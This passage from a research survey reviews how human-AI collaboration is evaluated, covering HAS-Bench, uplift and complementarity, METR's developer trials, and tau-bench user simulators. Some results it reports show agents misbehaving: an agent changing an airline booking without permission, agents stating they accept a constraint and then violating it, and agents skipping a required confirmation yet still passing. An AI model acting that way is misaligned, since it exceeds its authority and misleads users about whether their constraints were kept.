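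HAS-Bench also distinguishes clarification (supplying missing information), feedback and control, which correspond to the three kinds of human contribution in the survey by Zou and colleagues. Either the human or the agent can start each one.

In one task, the agent must move an airline booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, showed the flight it had found and got approval before making the change. When the human led, the result was also correct, but the task took 50% more turns.

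Wu and colleagues tested five models in six fields: retail, telecom, airlines, research, coding and bargaining. Equal partnership between a person and an agent raised the task score by up to 36.7 points over the agent working alone, and completed up to 65.4% of the tasks the agent had failed alone. As in Collaborative Gym, part of the gain comes from the human giving the agent information it did not have. Giving the human more authority brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse.

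### Repairing misunderstandings

A person and an agent can exchange many questions and corrections and still mean different things. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether the two reach common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share.

The benchmark builds on decades of experiments with pairs of people. When two people talk about unfamiliar shapes, they begin with long descriptions and gradually settle on short names, so "the one that looks like a bird with a broken wing" might become "the bird". They also need fewer questions and corrections over time. Pairs who can't see the same workspace talk more, ask for more confirmation and take longer.

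Poelitz and colleagues had people solve a puzzle online with GPT-4.1. The partners had to talk, act together and correct misunderstandings, and the conditions varied how well they could follow the state of the puzzle. The benchmark measures how efficiently partners communicate, whether they improve with practice, and how they check and repair their understanding. The study reproduced established findings about human pairs but also showed clear differences when the partner was an AI. Because the study used only one model, it is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about AI partners in general.

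An agent that repeats the person's name for a shape may seem to understand the name when it doesn't. The puzzle reveals this because the partners also have to make the right moves together.

| Benchmark | Human partner | Sample | Score for the result | Score for the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4o; real people | 312 simulated tasks; 99 people in 150 sessions | Delivery and quality | Balance of initiative; satisfaction |
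| Hayati and colleagues | Real professionals | 50 people; 692 labelled contributions | Participants' ratings of quality | Use of contributions; satisfaction |
| Liu and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with a script | 101 tasks; 33 configurations | Check of the final state | Checklist in five areas |
| Wu and colleagues | Configurable persona | Six fields; five models | Task score | Questions, use of feedback, control, safety and cost |
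| Poelitz and colleagues | Real people online | One AI model | Success in the puzzle | Efficiency, learning, checking and repair |

### Which behaviour deserves credit

Scoring agents by the number of questions they ask rewards them for asking too many. In one Collaborative Gym session about COVID-19 and birth rates, the agent asked which factors to focus on, and the user named demographic factors and the time frame. The agent asked which ones, the user listed three demographic factors, and the agent had to ask about the time frame again. Later it asked how to handle non-numeric entries in a column, which was more useful because a wrong guess could have changed the results.

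A better score would weigh the inconvenience of asking against the harm from guessing wrong. Under RealCLI, an agent should ask before a casual request leads to something irreversible, but if an instruction is merely ambiguous, it can state its assumption and carry on. HAS-Bench includes a measure of whether a request to the human was justified. Voters in Computer Agent Arena favoured agents that asked only one or two questions.

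RealCLI scores the agent's first response after a situation arises. If the checklist requires an unprompted warning, the agent gets no credit for giving one only after the user has pressed for it.

Evidence is mixed on whether people like working at the same time as an agent. Shao and colleagues tested Collaborative Gym on travel planning and data analysis, with 20 professionals for each task. Each professional tried the normal version and one that forced them to take turns with the agent. In each task, 14 of the 20 preferred the normal version. Average satisfaction was also higher with the normal version, at 3.95 versus 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 versus 3.55 for data analysis. But Hayati and colleagues found that professionals tended to be less satisfied when more of their activity overlapped with the agent's (a correlation of −0.24).

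Only the first of these was a controlled comparison. In Kolab, people may have started doing other things because the agent was slow or had gone wrong. They also often worked in separate programs, where the agent could not see their changes. Working at the same time may therefore help mainly when each partner can see what the other is doing.

In RealCLI's Claude Code runs, agents passed 98.8% of situations in which the user changed a requirement several times, but only 54.4% of situations that required remembering an earlier constraint and 29.3% of situations with conflicting instructions. A test that only checked whether the agent followed the latest message would have missed these weaknesses.

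An agent can also accept a constraint in conversation and then ignore it. When agents failed to keep a constraint, the finished work violated it in 91.3% of cases. Agents passed every communication check in 53.3% of the violations where such checks applied.

An agent should not follow every correction. RealCLI gives credit for objecting when a user insists on something dangerous, whereas a measure based only on the user's approval might penalise the agent for objecting.

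**User control.** Real users in Collaborative Gym took 21% to 32% of their actions directly in the workspace, and used the rest to send messages or wait. Shao and colleagues conclude that people value this control. But the share was highest in the related-work task, where people were least satisfied, so some of them may have stepped in because the agent was doing badly. The extra turns in HAS-Bench's airline example show that control also takes up the user's time.

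**Satisfaction.** The person's rating is the most direct measure of how the collaboration felt, but it does not show which behaviour caused the feeling. It also makes good sessions hard to distinguish from very good ones. In Kolab, for example, participants gave the top rating for collaboration in 54.9% of sessions and the second highest in 29.7%.

### Whether models can judge collaboration

Collecting participants' ratings is expensive, so Hayati and colleagues tested whether models could predict them. The models were shown the work step by step and estimated how the professional had rated the collaboration. Their estimates' correlation with the real ratings ranged from 0.01 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, which saw only about half of the steps. Always guessing the most common rating gave an average error of 0.682 points, slightly below the lowest average error of any model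 (0.685).

A low average error can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions were usually close because most ratings were high, but it could hardly detect an unhappy user. It predicted an average of 4.95 for steps that people had rated 5, and 4.83 for steps they had rated 1.

Models do somewhat better at identifying specific behaviour. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) studied people and agents in a game where each player starts with only one kind of tool and needs the other's help. Model judges looked for five kinds of behaviour, including asking for clarification and taking the partner's perspective, and their agreement with human annotators ranged from fair to substantial. Agreement was moderate for the initiative labels in Collaborative Gym, where the model's average Cohen's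 κ with two annotators was 0.425 on 60 messages. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

These annotators were observers who had not worked with the agent. A model may agree with an observer that the agent asked a question, yet fail to predict whether the user found the question helpful or annoying. *CollabBench* (2026) pairs agents with simulated players of different personalities in cooperative games and scores the agents on helpfulness, trust and empathy. Its training method raised these scores by 24.4%, but since models predict real people's satisfaction so poorly in Kolab, the increase is weak evidence that people would trust the trained agents more.

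RealCLI relies less on a judge's impression, because about a third of its checklist items use evidence from the computer itself, such as whether the agent made a backup before overwriting a file. This evidence overrides what the agent said. Claude Opus 4.8 judges the other items from the conversation, and GLM-5.3 plays the user. Both are also among the 11 models being tested. Repeating some of the sessions with a different user model, and having people mark a sample of them, would show whether either model scores higher because of its double role.

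## Comparing joint work with the person or the agent alone

Most participants in Collaborative Gym preferred the work they had produced with an agent to the agent's solo work, but nobody measured what they could have done without an agent. A full comparison needs three scores on the same kind of task: *P* for the person alone, *A* for the agent alone, and *J* for the two working jointly. These give two differences:

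uplift = *J* − *P*

complementarity = *J* − max(*P*, *A*)

Here max(*P*, *A*) is the better of the two solo scores. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, an agent scores 80 alone, and together they score 72. Uplift is 72 − 60 = 12, so the agent helps the person. Complementarity is 72 − 80 = −8, so the agent does better without the person. Positive complementarity means the pair does better than either does alone.

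Many of the studies below tested chatbots or classifiers, not agents that carry out tasks through tools. The comparison is calculated the same way for agents, but the results may not hold for agents that do most of the work themselves.

### Which decision each number informs

Uplift matters when a person is going to do the work anyway. If a hospital requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, a rise in the doctor's score from 60 to 72 is a reason to provide the agent, even though the agent alone scores 80.

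Complementarity matters when the agent could do the whole job. A value of −8 favours leaving the task to the agent if the score covers everything important. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that it may not. In reading medical scans, for example, a person who prevents rare but very serious errors can be worth including even if average accuracy falls. But a complementarity of 2 points may not justify an hour of a specialist's time.

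Two partners can often gain more from working together than you would guess from their solo scores. If the person and the agent in the example make mistakes independently, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of questions, and at least one is right on the other 92%. A pair that always recognised the right answer when either partner had it would score 92, for a complementarity of +12. Real partners often fail on the same hard questions, which reduces the possible gain.

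### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

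On average, people did better with AI than without it (uplift 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (complementarity −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews and identified birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, an uplift of 14 points and a complementarity of −4. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so uplift and complementarity were both +9.

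The same pattern held across the whole collection. Complementarity averaged +0.46 when the person was better alone and −0.54 when the AI was. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

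Complementarity was also negative for tasks in which people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and positive for tasks in which they created something (0.19). The positive estimate comes from only 34 results, and the true value could easily be zero.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant it would fade as AI improved. But an update by the same researchers suggests that the loss persists with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with an average uplift of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and an average complementarity of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The intervals overlap with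 those from 2024, so there is no clear evidence that the loss has grown.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results count towards the second number, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and those that did may differ from the rest. The collection also leaves out work that has not passed peer review, so the newest models are largely missing. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The uplift figure may be somewhat too high, since both analyses found signs that small studies with disappointing results are missing from the literature.

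Uplift and complementarity were both higher in the 2026 data when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. These experiments may differ from the rest in many other ways, so the result doesn't prove that dividing the work helps, but it is a reason to test it.

### Two experiments with conversation

In many of the older experiments, the AI gave an answer and the person could not reply. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that people improved by 24 points when working with GPT-4o and by 16 when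 working with Llama.

Adding these estimates to the average human score gives a rough idea of complementarity:

| Task and AI | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, classifier | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs, classifier | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o | 55.5 | 71 | about 80 | +24 | about +9 |
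| Multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 39 | about 72 | +16 | about +16 |

People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and an explanation but could not discuss them. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than people who had not. They also achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

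Conversation doesn't always help, however. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

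When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Uplift was about zero for the action, where these participants did no better than the control group, and negative for conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one. Complementarity was worse than −60 points for conditions and about −12 points for the action.

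Correct answers were lost at several points in the conversations. Depending on the model, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below its success rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants supplied more later. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants, who had to choose among them, ended up with lists that were only slightly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

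When the chatbot was tested alone, it received a complete description written by doctors. A patient at home has nobody to write one, so the large negative complementarity does not mean that patients should leave the decision to a chatbot. The solo score shows what the model could do with perfect information. In this case, uplift over the control group is the better guide to whether the public benefits.

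The difference in tasks probably partly explains the contrast with Riedl and Weidmann. A multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it, while the medical scenarios used by Bean and colleagues included irrelevant details so that participants had to decide what to report. Both studies used models from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues did not test them.

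Some people also get more out of an AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann made separate estimates of each person's ability to work alone and with AI, and found a correlation of at most 0.64 between the two. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had did better with it, but no better alone. An evaluator who recruits only strong solo performers could therefore misjudge how much an agent helps, even among people with similar expertise.

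### Developers with and without AI

The hardest part of measuring uplift at work is making a fair comparison, because people choose when to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, handled this by randomising tasks in a METR trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They defined each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. This prevents AI use from inflating the results by splitting work into more tasks or producing more lines of code, as it could in studies that count tasks or lines.

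The outcome was the percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A negative *S* means that AI saved time, which is positive uplift. The researchers adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take, because one group might have received harder tasks by chance.

Tasks took developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a 38% reduction, and economics experts 39%.

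Since developers could always choose not to use AI, the slowdown suggests they often used it when it made them slower. They mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date. Becker and colleagues note that the developers were experts in large projects with high standards, where an assistant has less to add. The more lasting result is that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The trial had no condition in which AI did the tasks alone, so it can't show complementarity.

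METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the earlier trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). But it considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

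Suppose, for example, that half of a developer's tasks take four hours without AI and one hour with it, while the other half take four hours either way. Across all tasks, *S* = (1 + 4) / (4 + 4) − 1 = −37.5%. If the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured effect would be zero, however many tasks the trial includes.

METR found other problems. It had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that didn't allow AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the measured average time without AI is too short. Developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR believes the true time savings were probably larger than it estimated, but it can't say by how much.

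Using fixed tasks instead removes developers' temptation to hold work back, but is less realistic. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI also solves this problem, but more developers may refuse to take part, and the trial is less able to detect an effect. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay.

Surveys don't need a control group, but they rely on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew how far off developers' estimates had been in 2025.

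### When the assisted worker is another model

Replacing the person with a weaker model makes such comparisons much cheaper. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on seven realistic work tasks. In automation mode, a model does the task itself. In augmentation mode, the model writes guidance for a standard, less capable worker model, which then does the task. A panel of language models compares the results without being told which model or mode produced them, and the researchers repeat everything ten times.

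The two rankings were only modestly correlated. The model that was best at doing the work was outperformed as an assistant on five of the seven tasks. Guidance often made the worker's results worse. On three tasks, the worker did better alone than with any assistant, and only one assistant improved the worker's results on average.

A model that works well alone is therefore not always a good adviser. This is a good reason to test assistance separately, but the results do not show which models help people most, because the assisted worker here is a model. A person can ignore bad advice, ask what it means, or bring knowledge that the assistant lacks, while a weak model may follow long instructions badly. The assistant also writes its guidance without any discussion, which makes the setting closer to the older advice experiments than to a conversation. Finally, a model that does not rank first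 at assisting may still be a close second.

Uplift also depends on the worker. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models build supporting software for weaker ones, and the gain is larger when the weaker model has more room to improve (a correlation of 0.75). Part of this correlation is automatic, because the unaided score is subtracted to calculate both the gain and the room for improvement, so a score that is low by chance makes both look larger. A worker who scores 90 out of 100 alone also can't gain more than 10 points, while one who scores 60 can gain 40. An uplift of 10 in one study and 30 in another may therefore reflect differences between the workers more than between the assistants, so researchers should also report the scores with and without assistance.

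### The proposal for centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue that joint testing, which they call centaur evaluation, should be much more common. They worry, partly for economic reasons, that developers who compete on how well models do human tasks on their own will build systems that replace people instead of helping them.

Their project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, specifies what such an evaluation must define: who the people are and what training they get, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result, including limits on time and computing. Publishing transcripts is optional. Unlike the process scores in RealCLI or HAS-Bench, the main measure is what the team achieves with given resources:

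*Y* = *fᵢ*(*K*, *L*).

*Y* is the performance of the team with model *i*, *K* is the amount of computing or text the model may use, and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. The person alone scores *fᵢ*(0, *L*), and the model alone scores *fᵢ*(*K*, 0). The model therefore adds *Y* − *fᵢ*(0, *L*) to the person's score, and the person adds *Y* − *fᵢ*(*K*, 0) to the model's. Complementarity is the smaller of these two differences. In the opening example, the agent adds 12 and the person adds −8, so complementarity is −8.

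Measuring scores at different amounts of human time also helps to decide how much of it to use. Suppose that an agent scores 80 alone, a person alone scores less, and the two together score 86 with ten minutes of the person's time and 87 with thirty. A test that measured joint work only at thirty minutes would show a complementarity of 7, but not that the last twenty minutes added only 1 of those points.

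The lab suggests running such evaluations by paying online workers to take part, making controlled comparisons within products people already use, or holding competitions between teams. Researchers could also open existing benchmarks to teams, which is easier than designing new tasks but may reflect real work less well. According to the page, the lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

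### Cost, speed and what solo scores miss

Joint testing is slow and expensive, and its results may soon be out of date. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says such testing is rare because it takes time and money, is harder to reproduce, and calls for experience with experiments that many machine-learning teams lack.

The cost of such a study depends mainly on who takes part. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the final sample. Becker and colleagues paid 16 experts $150 an hour for a total of roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000.

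Delay is harder to avoid. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced all three they tested. As agents improve, joint work may also have less room to beat the agent alone. If an agent scores 98 out of 100 alone, complementarity can't exceed 2 points on that test. METR's experience also shows that the person-alone baseline becomes harder to measure as people get used to AI.

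The evidence supports the claim that a high solo score does not guarantee a good joint result. This is weaker than the main reply, which is that a solo score does not predict how well people will do with a model. The medical study provides the clearest evidence. The researchers also scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Across models and scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did.

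There is less evidence that solo scores rank models in the wrong order for human users. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 32 points when the models worked alone to about 8 when they worked with users. The order did not reverse, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a tie. CentaurBench found clearer changes in rank, but it used a model in place of the human worker. Solo scores are still useful, because the strongest predictor of uplift in the 2026 meta-analysis was whether the AI outperformed the person when each worked alone.

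A joint test is most worthwhile when the agent depends on what a person tells it or when a person has to act on its output, as when a patient describes symptoms at home.

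## Simulated users and how closely they match people

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a user simulator instead. How well the scores reflect real use then depends on how closely the simulator resembles a person. (Games often use a human proxy instead, which is trained on records of human play.) Three studies from 2026 test this resemblance. Two replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, with people.

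### One conversation in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline whose customers an agent has to serve. In one shop task, a language model plays a customer, Mei Davis. The model's instructions, which the agent never sees, describe Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief". Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know how much each would save.

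The agent has 15 tools, mostly for looking up or changing records, and a document with the shop's rules. One rule is that each delivered order allows only one return or exchange. The simulated customer doesn't know this and can't see the agent's tool calls. A successful conversation could go like this:

1. The customer asks for the return and the exchange together.
2. The agent looks up the order and finds that the rules allow only one of them.
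3. The agent works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tells the customer both figures.
4. The customer chooses the return, and the agent asks for confirmation and records it.
5. The customer's model ends the conversation with a stop marker.

A program then calculates

reward = *r*(action) × *r*(output).

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, here with the bottle returned and nothing else changed. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent may word its messages as it likes and look up whatever it needs.

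This check works only if each set of instructions allows exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions. An agent can still break a rule and pass. For example, it gets full marks even if it records the return without asking for confirmation.

The simulated customer can also cause a failure. In one task, it accepted the agent's recommended lamp without checking whether the lamp had the requested features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers make such mistakes too and that agents should cope with them. That is reasonable, but the agent's score then depends on how often the model simulating the customer makes them.

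In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks, or about 53% of all 165. By 2026 GPT-5.2 was completing up to 77.8% of them, depending on which model played the customer.

### When the user has to act too

Simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom company whose simulated customers each have a simulated phone with 30 functions. The agent can change the customer's account, for instance by enabling roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or read the status bar. A task succeeds if the phone is in the right state at the end.

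A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more functions that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. The program produces 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer as a baseline. The agent received a summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. When it had to guide a customer instead, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

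Giving the customer a phone also made the simulator more reliable, because it could look up the phone's state instead of inventing an answer. Two annotators read each conversation and marked the simulator's errors. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible.

| Setting | Conversations checked | With any simulator error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
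| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The simulator makes critical errors in 12% of the shop conversations, so even a perfect agent would complete only about 88% of those tasks. Differences between agents near that level would largely reflect the simulator's mistakes. In the telecom tasks, critical errors occurred in three conversations (6%) and could explain up to about 6 of the 18 points that GPT-4.1 lost. These samples are small, so only the drop in total errors is clear.

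The simulated customer's personality also affects how well agents do, and so does leaving it out. Agents did better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who knew little about phones. When the instructions described no personality, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

### Replaying developers' sessions

The customers in both benchmarks are invented, whereas SWE-Together starts from recordings of developers working with coding agents. Wu and colleagues kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, fewer than 1%, because they needed sessions with a clear goal, code they could restore, and a result they could check on a local machine. These requirements exclude much of the open-ended work in which a user's reactions might matter most.

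After each turn by the agent, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did. It also has notes on what the original developer wanted and what prompted each later message. By default it stays silent, but it can instead ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or point the agent to something outside the project.

To check the simulator, Wu and colleagues measured how many of the original requests it expressed (recall) and how far its messages stayed within the original scope (precision):

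intent coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision.

The result was between 0.68 and 0.72 for all seven agents tested, so the simulator behaved similarly with each. However, recall was only 0.71 to 0.74. Some of the missing requests may have been unnecessary because the agent had already done the work.

Four people also tried to pick the session with the real developer from pairs of sessions. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they could not reliably tell the two apart. But the simulator's instructions contain the developer's own later messages, which makes it easy to sound like the developer. The same simulator often let the agent continue where the real developer had stepped in, as the comparison with SWE-WhatIf showed.

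Kim and colleagues tested steering more directly. In SWE-WhatIf, each of the user's wishes has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for raising it, such as a failing test. After every turn, the simulator checks which of these the agent's work has met. The test compared an agent told to avoid what the developer had objected to with one told to repeat it. With a faithful simulator, the first agent should get a better score, which combines completed goals with the number of messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf, the first agent won on 52 of the 89 tasks and lost on 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With the SWE-Together simulator, its win rate was 55.6%, which is not clearly different from chance.

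Sixteen users of coding agents then read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found their simulated selves too formal or too insistent.

### Putting people in the customer's place

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 τ-bench retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each average covers only three runs, and Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the benchmark in training. Still, a developer could raise an agent's score by almost 9 percentage points just by choosing a different model to play the customer.

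The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer on 18 of the shop tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks on which the agent never succeeded, three on which it succeeded once, and so on up to three on which it succeeded all five times. The agent's success rate with the simulated customer on these 18 tasks is therefore 50.0% by design. With participants in the US, it was 45.2%. This figure should be compared with the 50.0%, not with the scores on all 115 tasks, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult tasks.

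A gap of about 5 points looks small, but the averages hide larger differences in both directions. To measure these, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* |*sᵢ*(people) − *sᵢ*(simulated)|.

Here *sᵢ* is the success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars make every difference positive, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. For US participants the error was 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs. If all six levels have equal weight, these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0) / 6 ≈ 8.6 of the 15.1 points.

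Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of failing all five runs and being counted as a 0% task. People who tried it later would probably succeed more often than that. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a long second series of runs with the *same* simulator would show a calibration error of about 9 points. The gap at the 60% level is better evidence of a real difference between the simulator and people, because this effect would lower the success rate on those tasks only to about 57%. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result a lot.

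### Differences by dialect

Half of the US groups were White speakers of Standard American English, and half were Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants reported their own race and dialect.

| US participants | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
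| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The difference in success remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with the first group's odds of success about 1.8 times as high. The problem with five-run difficulty levels doesn't affect this comparison, because both groups worked on the same pool of tasks. The gap was widest among older participants, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in the others.

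On average, the simulated customer's result of 50.0% was almost the same as that for speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points higher than that for the other group. An evaluator who used only the simulator would not have seen this gap.

The agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% with the other group. The cause is unclear. The study recruited by race and dialect together, so it can't separate their effects, and the two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, differences that were not significant.

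Simple changes to the simulator's instructions reduced its calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

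### An index of resemblance

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the US play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each worked through every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. They then compared these people with 31 language models playing the same role.

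The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

Each behaviour score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the value for people, the score for one measure is

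100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 ≈ 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when the researchers compared people with other people.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
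| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
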